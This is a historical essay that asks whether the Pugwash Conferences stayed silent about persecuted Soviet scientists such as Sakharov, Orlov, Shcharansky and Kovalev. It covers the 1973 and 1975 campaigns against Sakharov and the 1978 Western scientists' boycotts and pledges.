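# Pugwash and the Persecuted Soviet Scientists: Sakharov, the Boycotts and the Price of Access

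## What Pugwash was, and what it was accused of

The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs are international meetings, begun in 1957, at which scientists from rival countries talk in private about nuclear weapons and the prevention of war. In the 1970s and 1980s, critics charged that Pugwash kept its Soviet participants by staying silent about other Soviet scientists whom the state had dismissed, exiled or imprisoned for their opinions. The best known of these critics, the physicist Andrei Sakharov, was one of the persecuted scientists.

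Sakharov's complaint had two parts. According to *Two Letters to the Pugwash*, a conference paper on the letters he sent the organisation in 1975 and 1982, he thought that Soviet delegates came as "well-disciplined functionaries of one gigantic bureaucratic machine". If he was right, the talks were worth less than Western participants supposed, regardless of what anyone said about prisoners. He also wanted Pugwash to judge both superpowers by one standard and to defend persecuted scientists. One could accept his description of the delegates and still reject the demand, on the ground that functionaries with access to the Kremlin were exactly the people worth meeting.

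### A private forum

Pugwash grew out of alarm at the hydrogen bomb. In London on 9 July 1955, the philosopher Bertrand Russell read out a statement that he, Albert Einstein and nine others had signed. The Russell–Einstein Manifesto urged governments to settle their disputes peacefully and scientists to "assemble in conference". Twenty-two scientists did so in July 1957, four of them from the Soviet Union, as Kraft and Sachse recount in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* (2020). They met in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia, and the businessman Cyrus Eaton paid for the meeting.

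*The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018) lists three aims set at that first meeting: influencing governments, keeping scientists in touch with one another and educating the public. The first two called for discretion and the third for publicity, and in practice Pugwash usually chose discretion. The leadership invited people as individuals. Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who ran the organisation until 1973, liked to say that they came "representing nobody but ourselves". Under a rule of non-attribution, participants were not to tell outsiders who had said what. To encourage unplanned conversations, the organisers set aside small rooms and filled the evenings with banquets, concerts and walks.

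Western governments distrusted Pugwash at first. Kraft and Sachse write that by the early 1960s, Washington and London had begun to see a use for it and to send their own people. Such talks between unofficial participants, often held with their governments' knowledge, are now called track two dialogue. Pugwash and Rotblat shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

### The Soviet side of the table

Soviet scientists also came "as individuals", but communist governments chose their participants for political reliability, briefed them before each conference and debriefed them afterwards. The Soviet Pugwash Committee, which handled participation, was part of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Kraft and colleagues note that from the 1960s the host country's academy paid for each conference, and that in several countries the national scientific institutions served as go-betweens for Pugwash scientists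 and the government. A Soviet scientist who had fallen out with the authorities therefore had little prospect of attending a Pugwash meeting, even if he was as distinguished as Sakharov, who had been a full member of the Academy since 1953.

In November 1975 Sakharov told Jeremy Stone, director of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), an arms control group that also campaigned for Soviet colleagues, that Soviet authorities tried to keep relations with American scientists under strict ideological control. The Soviet participants in Pugwash, he said, offered "a good model" of how they did it. Stone printed the statement in FAS's *Helsinki & the Soviet Scientist* (1975). He had seen something similar himself at the 1973 Pugwash conference in Finland, to which he had submitted a paper arguing that détente, the easing of tension between East and West, would create problems for scientific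 cooperation. By Stone's account, the academician Moisei Markov in effect ordered the Soviet delegation to "cool it" in responding to him. The order made the exchange milder, which Stone may have welcomed, but it also suggests that the delegates were not free to respond as independent scientists.

The Western leaders of Pugwash knew all this. Kraft and Sachse insist that there was "no naivety" on the point. They borrow the political scientist Matthew Evangelista's idea of a "paradox of state strength": Soviet participants could reach the centre of power in their country but could not criticise it, while Western participants could criticise freely but often had trouble getting a hearing. The Westerners valued the Soviet connection above anything else they had, and they knew that it depended on goodwill. This is the best defence of Pugwash's reticence and also the reason to suspect it, since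 people who value a connection that much will find grounds for not endangering it.

### Who could speak for Pugwash

Only the Pugwash Council or its Executive Committee could issue official statements on behalf of Pugwash, according to a notice in its January newsletter (Pugwash 1979). Reports of meetings represented the views of the people who attended, so a delegate who denounced the Soviet Union over dinner, or even in a working group, did not commit Pugwash to anything. The Council was the governing body, and the Executive Committee was a smaller group that met between Council sessions. Markov represented the Soviet Academy on the Executive Committee. Any official statement about a Soviet prisoner would have had to come from that committee or from the larger Council.

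These bodies could make public statements when they wished to. In May 1978, Pugwash published three submissions from its Executive Committee to a United Nations session on disarmament, including one on the social responsibility of scientists (Pugwash, 1978). But the leadership was wary of appearing to take sides. Martin Kaplan, a microbiologist who had just become Director-General, told the 1976 conference in East Germany that participants must avoid scoring points for any establishment or political viewpoint. He warned that for Pugwash "such an approach would be fatal" (Kaplan, 1976, *Report of the Director-General*).

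In the same speech, Kaplan said that governments listened to Pugwash because of its "scientific and moral authority". If protesting about an imprisoned physicist counted as point-scoring, his warning ruled it out, but staying silent might damage the moral authority he wanted to protect. Two years later, the Executive Committee still could not agree on how far Pugwash should "go public", according to the same January newsletter.

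### The scientists in question

Sakharov had helped build the Soviet hydrogen bomb. In *Andrei Sakharov From Exile*, Sakharov (1983) writes that he spent twenty years on secret weapons work and lost his clearance after his essay on peace and intellectual freedom appeared abroad in July 1968. From 1970 he put the defence of political prisoners first. He won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1975, and in January 1980 the authorities sent him without trial into internal exile, forcing him to live in an assigned place inside the country.

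The biologist Sergei Kovalev was awaiting trial when Stone visited Moscow in late 1975. He was charged with anti-Soviet slander or agitation over his human rights work. Under Soviet law, a statement was slander only if it was false and the speaker knew it was false, and FAS feared that no court would bother to establish either. Sakharov later named Kovalev among his friends who were serving long sentences.

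Viktor Brailovsky belonged to a different group, the refuseniks, Soviet citizens, often Jewish, who had been refused permission to emigrate and often lost their jobs for having asked. Scientists who lost their jobs also could not publish in Soviet journals, which would not consider an article without a letter from the author's superior confirming that it held no secrets. Some refuseniks kept up their science at a Sunday seminar in a Moscow flat, where the programme Stone copied down lists Brailovsky as a speaker in February 1976. In May 1975 the KGB, the Soviet security service, had said the seminar could continue as a local affair but must not receive foreign scientists. If it did, the KGB would treat it as a branch of Israeli intelligence, which would have made attendance a capital offence.

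The physicist Yuri Orlov had lost his post after writing to the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, in defence of the novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn. In May 1976 he founded the Moscow Helsinki Group to record the Soviet government's breaches of an agreement it had signed the year before. Anatoly Shcharansky, a computer specialist and refusenik, joined him. Both men received long sentences for this monitoring, according to *2400 U.S. Scientists Warn USSR*, a report by the news agency JTA on the American response.

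### Why Helsinki mattered

That agreement was the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which 35 states linked security in Europe with respect for human rights. Before the Act, Soviet officials could answer a foreign complaint about a prisoner by saying that the matter was internal, and they continued to do so afterwards. FAS summarised the official Soviet view as being that the humanitarian part of the Act was an agenda for future talks and gave outsiders no standing to complain; the usual reply to critics amounted to "mind your own business".

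FAS based its answer on the text of the Helsinki accords. The signatories had promised to respect "freedom of thought, conscience, religion or belief", which can only concern what a state does at home. They had also agreed that respect for human rights was "an essential factor" for peace and for cooperation among states. On this reading, a foreigner who asked about Orlov was asking whether a signatory had kept its word. Sakharov put it more strongly, saying that the whole point of the accords was "mutual monitoring, not mutual evasion of difficult problems". The US State Department reasoned similarly early in 1977. The Harvard Crimson's *Professors Protest Dissidents Arrest* records that the department warned Moscow that harassing Sakharov conflicted with accepted international standards, meaning Helsinki.

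At first the Act changed little for people inside the Soviet Union. The refusenik Alexander Lerner was at the visa office an hour after the signing and asked whether the Act would improve the situation. The officials replied by asking him how the situation could be improved. In November, members of the Sunday seminar told Stone that none of them had received permission to leave in the past seven or eight months.

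After the Act, though, Pugwash could no longer excuse itself by saying that prisoners lay outside its subject of peace and security, because 35 governments had just agreed in writing that they were part of it. Pugwash did not object to the Act. Kaplan listed endorsing it among the things that were "not enough" without concrete action, and he called it the Helsinki agreement "on detente", which accurately describes only half of it.

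### Three ways of raising a case

Someone who wanted to help a scientist in trouble could name the scientist in a public statement, publicly affirm human rights without naming anyone, or raise the case privately, usually with an official or a well-placed colleague. "Pugwash was silent" may be true of named statements but false of general statements and private approaches, and much of the later quarrel comes from people using "silent" in different senses.

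A statement that names a prisoner does the most for that prisoner, but it also puts the most contact with Soviet scientists at risk. Sakharov wrote that public attention was the "only protection" he and his wife, Elena Bonner, had. A general statement carries much less risk. The Soviet government had signed a long list of such affirmations at Helsinki, so a Soviet delegate could sign another without conceding anything about Kovalev or Orlov.

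Private approaches are the hardest to judge, because each side can tell the story as it likes. FAS printed an example involving the US National Academy of Sciences (NAS), which ran formal exchanges with the Soviet Academy. During a visit to Moscow in 1975, the NAS foreign secretary, George Hammond, raised the case of Benjamin Levich, the highest-ranking refusenik, with a senior Soviet Academy official, G. K. Skryabin. Skryabin replied that the matter was not up to him. According to the refuseniks, Hammond said "O.K.", and Skryabin afterwards told them with some relish that the Americans had complained, been rebuffed and would be no further help. The refuseniks believed the conversation had taken place at a cocktail party, but Hammond said it had come at the end of a serious three-hour discussion.

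Sakharov thought a personal word from a Western official who met the Soviet leaders had particular value, because most letters and appeals never reached them. He wanted both diplomacy and publicity, and in many cases a break in scientific contacts too. Some of his Moscow colleagues were harsher. In a letter that circulated unofficially in January 1983 and appears in the same pamphlet, they warned that the KGB would cite visits by foreign scientists as evidence that the West had forgotten Sakharov, and that concern expressed privately would not prevent this.

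### What would settle the charge, and what the record holds

To test the accusation in any one case, one has to know who at Pugwash spoke, what they said and in which of these forms, since a delegate's remark, a national group's letter and a Council statement carry very different weight. One also has to know how much access the speaker risked and what happened to the prisoner afterwards.

Access was worth protecting only if it achieved something. Kaplan credited Pugwash with contributing to the partial test ban, the strategic arms talks, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention, but Kraft and Sachse consider its influence on governments difficult to document at all. It is also hard to tell what caused a particular result. Bonner's 1975 visa for an eye operation in Italy, granted one day after officials had refused it, has several possible explanations. Willy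 Brandt and the King of Belgium had both appealed for her, and Bonner herself had told an official that he would be to blame if she went blind. FAS had protested and had boycotted a conference of the World Federation of Scientific Workers. The visa came through on the last day of that conference. Soviet authorities presented it as a tribute to the conference, while FAS thought its own boycott had probably tipped the decision.

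The written sources for Pugwash are its quarterly newsletter, the letters of the people involved and archives such as Rotblat's papers in Cambridge. The newsletter went free to heads of state and to everyone who had attended a conference, including Soviet participants, so its editors knew who would be reading. It left out a great deal. Pugwash (1977) printed only one paragraph about a two-day Executive Committee meeting that Markov attended in December 1976, covering workshops, conference plans, publications and money. The committee's minutes are hardly fuller. Kraft and Sachse describe those of the early years as typically bare lists of agenda points. They write that the leaders preferred to handle sensitive business in person or by telephone rather than on paper, and they call the resulting gaps the "silences of the archive". Most of the research in their volume stops around 1965, well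 before the cases discussed here.

Participants may have raised Orlov's case in the meeting even if the newsletter does not mention him. Pugwash itself remarked in 1979 that private discussions were often as important as the written report. But a claim that Pugwash quietly helped a prisoner needs a letter, a diary or a witness to support it, just as the accusation that it stayed silent does.

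## The campaigns against Sakharov in 1973 and 1975, and his first letter to Pugwash

In July 1973 Olle Stenholm, a correspondent for Swedish radio and television, interviewed Sakharov, which angered the Soviet authorities. According to the Sakharov Center, Sakharov's central idea, that peace and international security cannot be separated from human rights, dates from about this time. The Center describes it as his alternative to the détente that Brezhnev and President Nixon were pursuing. On 2 August the chairman of the KGB, Yuri Andropov, and the chief prosecutor, Roman Rudenko, sent the Central Committee of the Communist Party a paper about a sustained public campaign against Sakharov. Joshua Rubenstein and Alexander Gribanov list the paper in the Stalin Digital Archive's *The KGB File of Andrei Sakharov*, a collection of secret reports, most of which the Russian authorities gave to Sakharov's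 widow, Bonner.

Nineteen days later Sakharov spoke to a group of Western correspondents. He called the Soviet Union a closed country "behind a mask", and said that détente would make the world safer only if the West prevented Soviet military superiority and tried to promote a more open society there. On 28 August, Soviet newspapers printed a letter in which 40 full members of the Soviet Academy accused him of actions that "discredit the good name of Soviet science". Sakharov recalled the letter and the campaign it opened in memoirs excerpted in Time as *Sakharov*. The press also ran letters from workers, artists, writers and composers.

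Andropov and Rudenko had written to the Central Committee about a campaign before Sakharov made the statements to correspondents that the academicians' letter seemed to answer. *Civic Activity*, an online biography on sakharov.space, attributes the campaign to the KGB's initiative. The letter is therefore poor evidence of what the forty thought of Sakharov, but it is better evidence of what senior members of the Academy would sign. That matters here because the Academy also housed the Soviet Pugwash Committee.

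### The cable from Washington

The NAS responded by cabling the mathematician Mstislav Keldysh, then president of the Soviet Academy. It warned him that "harassment or detention of Sakharov will have severe effects" on relations between American and Soviet scientists and could undo recent efforts to increase exchanges. Time quoted the cable, along with an American specialist on the Soviet Union who thought it might have more effect than the loss of trade privileges. If the NAS carried out the threat, he expected the whole Soviet scientific community to suffer and Soviet access to Western technology to shrink.

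The cable was a named statement with a condition attached, and the NAS could act on it because it ran the American side of the exchanges. But the condition was loosely worded. The national press campaign was already harassment in any ordinary sense, yet Time reported no suspension of exchanges. In practice, the cable was a warning about what the authorities might do next. Soviet authorities had threatened to put Sakharov on trial, and many Western observers thought the press campaign would lead to his arrest or exile.

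After ten days the campaign stopped abruptly. The Soviet government also stopped jamming the Russian-language broadcasts of the Voice of America, the BBC and West German radio for the first time since 1968.

Scientists were far from the only people protesting, so this does not prove that a firm warning works. Chancellor Willy Brandt of West Germany declared his "solidarity" with Sakharov and other dissidents, and Chancellor Bruno Kreisky of Austria spoke up for them too. The Soviet government wanted most-favoured-nation status from the United States, which would have lowered American tariffs on its exports. The bill to grant it had to pass through a House committee whose chairman, Wilbur Mills, said that he could not see trade expanding if it meant the "martyrdom" of men like Sakharov and Solzhenitsyn. The talks on European security that led to the Helsinki Final Act two years later were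 also about to resume in Geneva.

The Soviet concessions fit the government protests better than they fit the cable. Western delegations to the security talks had been insisting on a free exchange of ideas and information, and an end to jamming partly met that demand. The government newspaper *Izvestia* told readers that the Geneva meeting would take place in a favourable climate. The order of events also does little to support the scientists' case. Ten days from 28 August is about 7 September, and *Time* gave no date for the cable, which it described along with a week of other protests.

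The KGB's papers seem to support this, judging only by their titles. On 17 September Andropov wrote to the Central Committee about détente and the need to "neutralize" Sakharov and Solzhenitsyn. The next day one of his deputies reported on Sakharov's support for the Jackson amendment, a proposal in Congress to make the trade privileges conditional on free emigration. None of the September titles in the Stalin Digital Archive mentions the NAS or scientific exchanges. This is weak evidence, because the editors worked from 204 documents, while the KGB secretariat issued more than three thousand a year.

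One item in the same list suggests that an appeal from foreign scientists could reach the Soviet leadership. When a group of Nobel laureates cabled on behalf of Bonner in June 1975, Andropov forwarded the text with a Russian translation, and members of the Politburo, the party's ruling body, signed the translation in the margins. Soviet leaders may well have seen the NAS cable too. It most likely added to pressure that was already strong, though no one can now say how much.

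The authorities did not give up when the press campaign ended. On 28 September Rudenko and one of Andropov's deputies sent the prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, proposals for dealing with Sakharov and Solzhenitsyn, and the Politburo set up a special commission on the two men. By the following February the state had expelled Solzhenitsyn. Sakharov stayed in the country and remained free. He was one of the few Soviet citizens whose arrest could have lost the government a trade bill, so the fact that he avoided arrest in 1973 is little guide to what a cable would have done for a less famous scientist.

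The episode shows that the NAS could name Sakharov, threaten the exchanges and still keep its access. Two years later its foreign secretary was in Moscow for talks with the Soviet Academy. This counts against the fear, common among defenders of Pugwash, that a public statement would end contact. But the NAS could offer visits to American laboratories, which Soviet scientists and their government badly wanted. Pugwash offered conversation about arms control, and its leaders had reason to think the Soviets could more easily do without it.

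Time did not mention Pugwash among the protesters, but this is weak evidence that it was silent, since a private word from Rotblat or Kaplan to a Soviet colleague would hardly have reached a news magazine. Henry Kissinger, whom Nixon had just nominated as secretary of state, stated the case for restraint most clearly. He said that he was "dismayed" by the repression, but that American policy aimed to relax tensions, not to transform Soviet society. Sakharov disagreed in an open letter to Congress, calling the Jackson amendment a "minimum" condition for détente. He also asked the security conference to consider the dissidents being tortured in psychiatric hospitals.

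### The Nobel Prize and the seventy-two

The Nobel Committee awarded Sakharov the Peace Prize on 9 October 1975. He told the foreign journalists who brought him the news that he hoped it would benefit political prisoners, and he repeated his call for an amnesty. The fullest contemporary account of what followed is in *Sakharov's Friends & Foes* (1975), an issue of A Chronicle of Current Events, the journal that Soviet dissidents circulated in typescript to record political repression.

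The press attacks started on 11 October. Four days later Andropov asked the Central Committee to authorise measures against the award, in a note published as *Discrediting Sakharov* (2016). He proposed using KGB channels to place articles in the West about the absurdity of giving a peace prize to the inventor of a weapon of mass destruction. On 25 October *Izvestia* printed a declaration by 72 full and corresponding members of the Academy, who called the Nobel committee's decision "unworthy and provocative".

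Three writers, Lydia Chukovskaya, Vladimir Voinovich and Vladimir Kornilov, compared the declaration with an article published ten days earlier in the weekly *Literaturnaya gazeta* and found that it repeated the article almost word for word. Both texts charged that Sakharov had slandered the Soviet system, sympathised with the military regime in Chile and pitied Rudolf Hess, Hitler's former deputy. Sakharov had refuted the charge about Chile, and the remark about Hess had been taken out of context. If the writers were right about the wording, the scientists had signed a newspaper's text rather than their own. Telegrams to Sakharov are limited evidence, but they suggest that ordinary Soviet citizens were friendlier. He received 34 telegrams of congratulation from inside the country in the first two weeks, and only six hostile ones over a somewhat longer period.

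Veniamin Levich answered the declaration in an open letter to his "seventy-two colleagues". Like the signatories, he belonged to the Academy, where he held the lower rank of corresponding member. He was also the refusenik whose case the NAS raised in Moscow that year. He asked what could have led scientists, many of whom had served learning well, to sign "a document so far removed from truth and justice".

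Other dissidents tried to answer his question. A group that included Yuri Orlov and the physicist Valentin Turchin assumed that most of the signatories had been deceived, because the man in the declaration bore no resemblance to the real Sakharov. The literary critic Lev Kopelev wrote that refusing to sign would have been dangerous before Stalin's death in 1953, but that a scientist who refused now risked only the "temporary disfavour of the authorities" or slight difficulties in his career. Kopelev's explanation is worse for Pugwash, because a delegate who had signed to avoid a minor inconvenience would probably go on following instructions at a conference, while one who had been misled about Sakharov might listen to a Western colleague over dinner.

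It is unclear whether the same people signed the letters and attended Pugwash. The Chronicle of Current Events gives the number of signatories in 1975 but not their names, and sakharov.space does the same for 1973. Neither account shows whether Moisei Markov signed either text. His signature would mean that a man who had publicly denounced Sakharov sat on the Pugwash Executive Committee, while its absence would support Kopelev's view that a prominent scientist could decline. The sources do confirm an institutional link, since the glossary to *The KGB File of Andrei Sakharov* records that Vladimir Kotelnikov, a vice president of the Academy, protested against the prize.

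On 12 November the Moscow visa office refused to let Sakharov travel to Oslo, on the ground that he knew military secrets. Four days later Andropov, Rudenko and Dmitri Ustinov, who became defence minister in 1976, proposed to the Central Committee that the state expel him and Bonner from Moscow. The leadership did not do so until January 1980. Expelling him weeks after he had won the Nobel Peace Prize would have been embarrassing, which may partly explain the delay, though no available document says so.

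The prize did not visibly help Sergei Kovalev. Sakharov had invited him to the ceremony on the grounds that no court had yet convicted him. On 10 December, while Bonner accepted the prize in Oslo, Sakharov was in Vilnius, trying unsuccessfully to enter the courtroom where Kovalev was on trial. The charges included producing and circulating the *Chronicle* and making statements in defence of prisoners. The court sentenced Kovalev to seven years in a strict-regime labour camp and three years of exile.

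Turchin, who had also gone to Vilnius, then wrote what he called a "not quite open" letter to the world's scientists, which appeared in FAS's *Organizational Steps and Missteps* (1976). He allowed anyone to circulate it among scientists but asked them to keep it out of the mass media. He wanted scientists to discuss the case before the wider public commented on it, and was not afraid of the authorities, who would read the letter anyway. His request fell between a public statement and a private approach, and a network of scientists used to talking confidentially could have met it without issuing any statement.

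### The letter to Kyoto

Sakharov had already written to Pugwash himself, three months before the prize. On 18 July 1975 Andropov sent the Central Committee a four-page report on Sakharov's statement to "the Pugwash Conference". *January-December 1975*, the Bukovsky Archive's catalogue of Soviet documents, identifies the meeting as the one in Kyoto. This was a symposium on nuclear disarmament held in August, not one of Pugwash's annual conferences, the next of which took place in Madras in January 1976.

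The dates show that the KGB knew of the letter at least two weeks before the meeting, which left time to prepare the Soviet participants for it. Sakharov wrote the letter before the Helsinki Final Act was signed on 1 August, so he could not yet cite the Act as a promise the Soviet government had signed. The symposium met after the signing, so its participants could have cited it.

It is much less certain what Sakharov asked for in the first letter. The 2026 summary of *Two Letters to the Pugwash* deals mainly with his 1982 letter, the source of the remark about functionaries, and does not show which of his demands he had already made in 1975. It also does not indicate whether anyone read the first letter aloud in Kyoto or whether Pugwash replied. Rubenstein and Gribanov printed the KGB's report on the 1982 letter but left out its report on the earlier one.

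Judging by Sakharov's other appeals from the period, his letter to Pugwash probably mentioned political prisoners. He often addressed international meetings while they were in the news. When the British prime minister, Harold Wilson, came to Moscow in February 1975, Sakharov called on him and Brezhnev to secure the release of Soviet political prisoners and reported a collective hunger strike in Vladimir prison. A Chronicle of Current Events' *Letters & Statements, March ’75* (2024) notes that he had made the same demand during the visits of Presidents Nixon and Ford the year before.

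He probably also explained why a meeting on disarmament should care about them. He set out that argument at length five months later in his Nobel lecture, *Peace, Progress, Human Rights* (1975). Disarmament, he said, required confidence between nations and inspection by international groups, and neither was possible without greater openness in society. Under his plan, each country would first declare its military strength, from the number of its warheads to the number of people liable for service. The countries would then remove either side's superiority in any particular region, so that no state could use an agreement about Europe to build up its forces on the Soviet–Chinese border. Finally, they would all reduce their forces together and in proportion.

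Such a plan depends on the first declarations being true. In a country with a free press and freedom to travel, journalists, scientists and emigrants can contradict a false figure. The Soviet state imprisoned people for publishing much less. Sakharov could therefore regard Kovalev's imprisonment as a matter of international security, not as a separate humanitarian concern that Pugwash might leave to others. He warned that if the democracies cooperated out of fear of their totalitarian neighbours, it would be an attempt at "ingratiating oneself with a formidable neighbor", and compared this to the Munich policy of the 1930s. He ended the lecture by naming 126 political prisoners.

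A good reply to this is that the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1972, while Soviet society was thoroughly closed. If limited agreements were possible with the Soviet Union as it was, it made sense to pursue them without waiting for the country to open up. Sakharov did not oppose such agreements, but he thought that without openness they would only postpone the danger. His case is stronger for the deep and general disarmament under discussion in Kyoto than for a treaty on a single type of weapon.

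The symposium did produce a public declaration on its own subject, the Yukawa–Tomonaga Manifesto, named after two Japanese physicists. Konuma recalls in the Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *Interview with Michiji Konuma on holding the Pugwash Conferences* that it called for an end to reliance on nuclear deterrence. Participants could criticise deterrence in general terms without criticising the Soviet government in particular. Pugwash arranged to continue the Kyoto discussions in 1976 at a workshop in Sukhumi, on the Soviet Black Sea coast. Participants who hoped for such a meeting had a reason to keep Sakharov's letter off the agenda, but there is no evidence yet that any of them did.

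## The trials of Orlov and Shcharansky in 1978 and the first mass pledge

Yuri Orlov helped to defend Sakharov against the 72 academicians in 1975, and by February 1977 he was in prison. He was an expert on particle accelerators and a corresponding member of the Armenian Academy of Sciences. He had worked in Yerevan before returning to Moscow in 1972, where he soon lost his job. The National Security Archive's *Remembering Professor Yuri Orlov* (2020) attributes this to his co-founding the first Soviet chapter of Amnesty International and speaking out for Sakharov. In September 1973 he wrote to Brezhnev that one cause of Soviet "intellectual backwardness" was the isolation of Soviet scientists from their Western colleagues, so foreign scientists who stayed away on his behalf would be withholding the contact he had asked for.

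### The charges and sentences

In May 1976 Orlov appealed to all the governments that had signed the Helsinki Final Act. He warned that a state would undermine "the very basis of the Accords" if it treated collecting information about violations as a crime. The Soviet authorities did so, charging him with anti-Soviet agitation and propaganda, and kept the public and the press out of the trial. On 18 May 1978 the court sentenced him to seven years' imprisonment and five years of internal exile.

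Orlov wrote three scientific papers while under investigation in Moscow's Lefortovo prison. Six supporters complained to Andropov and Brezhnev that the head of the prison would not send the papers to journals or give them to Orlov's wife. Their letter appears in A Chronicle of Current Events' *Letters and Statements, December 1978* (1978).

Anatoly Shcharansky, aged 30, went on trial for treason in July. The prosecutors accused him, among other things, of arranging to pass secret information about Soviet genetic engineering research to Western intelligence agencies. The court sentenced him to 13 years in prison and labour camp. Western scientists could judge Orlov's conduct because he had done his monitoring in public, but they had no way to check the accusation that Shcharansky had passed secrets.

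### From a telegram to cancelled visits

The first organised response came within days of Orlov's arrest. On 18 February 1977, 220 physicists from Europe and the United States, six of them Nobel laureates, sent a telegram to Anatoly Logunov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy. They named Orlov but did not say he was innocent, and asked only for someone to look into the affair properly. Richard Wilson, a Harvard physicist who signed, told The Harvard Crimson that they had to avoid "finding him innocent for something you do not know about". Wilson had some reason for hope. Six years earlier he had written privately about another imprisoned colleague, who was free three weeks later, though Wilson did not claim that his letter was the cause.

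The closed trial held fifteen months later did not satisfy that request. Nicolaas Bloembergen, a Harvard physicist on the council of the NAS, wrote to the president of the Soviet Academy that Western scientists had expressed their concern repeatedly "through official and private channels" and had met with "complete silence". He accepted that the Academy had no political control over the trials, but complained that its leaders would not even reply.

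His letter was one of several that American physicists sent in the week of the sentence, and Physics Today's *US physicists protest in response to Orlov sentence* reprinted much of the correspondence. An NAS delegation of twenty was due in Moscow from 22 to 26 May for a symposium on condensed matter theory. One member, David Pines, was already in the Soviet Union. The co-chairmen, William Brinkman and Elihu Abrahams, polled the other nineteen, who voted unanimously not to go. On 19 May the co-chairmen cabled the director of the Landau Institute in Moscow that the severity of the sentence and the lack of openness in the trial had made useful discussion impossible.

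They meant the refusal to be temporary. Brinkman said that Soviet theorists were very good and that he wanted "to keep the interactions going", but that the timing was "singularly bad". When he and Abrahams reached Pines in Moscow the next day, all three said they hoped the cancellation would not endanger plans for a joint meeting in the Soviet Union in 1979.

Bloembergen cancelled a three-and-a-half-week tour that was to include a lecture in memory of a Soviet scientist who had been a close friend. He told the student newspaper The Harvard Crimson, in *Scientists Cancel USSR Visits To Protest Trial of Dissident*, that the Soviet Union "shouldn't take it for granted" that exchanges would continue while it ignored such messages. A group of six nuclear physicists led by Allan Bromley of Yale postponed a two-week tour and explained why in a letter to the directors of eight Soviet research centres,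 which Physics Today printed in full in *Soviet boycott by US physicists over Orlov*. They set no conditions, but wrote that the American scientists whom joint programmes most needed were now so troubled that a visit would serve little purpose.

One cancellation affected Pugwash directly. Robert Marshak, a particle theorist and college president, cabled Logunov that he could not attend a seminar in the Soviet Union after the "inhuman punishment" of his colleague Orlov. He particularly regretted this because he had planned to help celebrate the seventieth birthday of Moisei Markov, the Soviet member of the Pugwash Executive Committee. Markov had attended the 1956 conference in Rochester, New York, where Marshak said the United States and the Soviet Union had resumed scientific exchanges. Marshak evidently thought he could protest about Orlov by name to Logunov, a senior Soviet academician,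 without ending his friendship with Markov.

In September, Marshak explained in Physics Today's *Orlov trial in perspective* why this case had provoked more anger than earlier crises. Scientific contacts had recovered quickly after the Soviet army crushed the Hungarian revolt in 1956, and had survived the U-2 spy plane affair, the Vietnam war and the invasion of Czechoslovakia. Scientists had regarded those as impersonal acts of state, he wrote, but the new trials involved "colleagues whom we know and respect". He asked the Soviet government to admit foreign observers to such trials, as President Nixon had agreed to do when the Soviets asked to observe the American trial of the activist Angela Davis.

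Marshak also insisted that the trial should not break up the strategic arms talks, détente or official scientific relations. On that view, a physicist could cancel his own visit while arms control specialists kept talking. A defender of Pugwash could fairly reply that its meetings were among the contacts Marshak wanted to keep. But Marshak wanted those contacts to continue alongside loud protest, and he gave no reason for people at the talks to stay silent about Orlov.

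The cancellations did not prevent the heavier sentence on Shcharansky two months later. His case is a weak test of their effect, because he had been in custody for over a year and the loss of a few seminars was unlikely to stop a treason trial already in preparation.

### The laureates' cable and the genetics congress

During Shcharansky's trial, 26 Nobel laureates protested "in the strongest possible terms" to the president of the Soviet Academy, in a cable sent by the Committee of Concerned Scientists, an American group of about 4,000 members. They warned that the trial would have a "deleterious effect" on Western scientists' willingness to take part in exchanges, the Jewish Telegraphic Agency reported. Like the NAS in 1973, they tied future cooperation to the treatment of a named individual, but they did not control any exchanges and could only warn of what other scientists might do.

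The best known of them in Moscow was probably the chemist Linus Pauling, who had won two Nobel Prizes and the Lenin Peace Prize and had signed the Russell–Einstein Manifesto. In September the sons of Orlov and Sergei Kovalev wrote to him about conditions in their fathers' camps and asked him to speak publicly about the two men's imprisonment.

The next dispute was over the International Congress of Genetics, due to open in Moscow on 21 August. In a letter to *Science*, the Committee of Concerned Scientists and a group of geneticists urged Western colleagues not to attend. Their supporters included the Nobel laureates Alfred Hershey and Howard Temin and four past presidents of the Genetics Society of America. They had a professional grievance because the prosecutors' accusation about genetic engineering had used their own field "as a weapon". They acknowledged that some geneticists would go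 anyway, and advised them to discuss the trials with Soviet participants and visit refuseniks and dissidents. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency reported the call in August, at most three weeks before the opening, when many people would already have made their arrangements.

Kovalev's son Ivan had asked for something different. On 27 June he wrote to the participants about his father, himself a biologist, and hoped they would express their opinion of his imprisonment. Those who attended could do that in front of Soviet geneticists instead of in a letter from home.

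That September, Sakharov took a middle position on the coming Moscow Olympics, according to A Chronicle of Current Events. He respected the motives of those who wanted a boycott, but proposed that each team take responsibility for one or more named prisoners and ask for their release as a condition of taking part. A Western delegation to a Pugwash conference could have adopted a prisoner in the same way. If the Soviet authorities had refused, the delegation would have had to stay away or abandon its condition.

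### What 2,400 scientists promised

Two physicists at the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California, Morris Pripstein and Denis Keefe, founded the longest-lasting campaign. Berkeley Lab's *Morris (Moishe) Pripstein* gives its original name as Scientists for Orlov and Sharansky (another spelling of Shcharansky), or SOS. In an abstract for the American Physical Society's *Andrei Sakharov Prize Talk*, Pripstein wrote that the guiding principle was to get individual scientists to act together, in public and by unorthodox means. For its first large public effort, in July 1978, SOS brought Shcharansky's wife, Avital, to the United States to meet scientists and speak at a rally in Berkeley. SOS had no funds, so the organisers charged the costs to their own credit cards and hoped that colleagues would repay them, according to a recollection published by the American Physical Society.

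SOS then circulated two statements, and by June 1979 more than 2,400 American scientists had signed one or the other. Most promised to "withhold all personal cooperation with the Soviet Union until Orlov and Shcharansky are released". This was a boycott in the strict sense, and it would bind the signers for more than a decade if both men served their full sentences.

The other signers might still take part in existing exchange programmes, so a physicist among them could spend a month at a Soviet institute under the NAS agreement. But they pledged not to attend international conferences in the Soviet Union, to oppose any expansion of the exchanges, and to campaign against the transfer of advanced technology.

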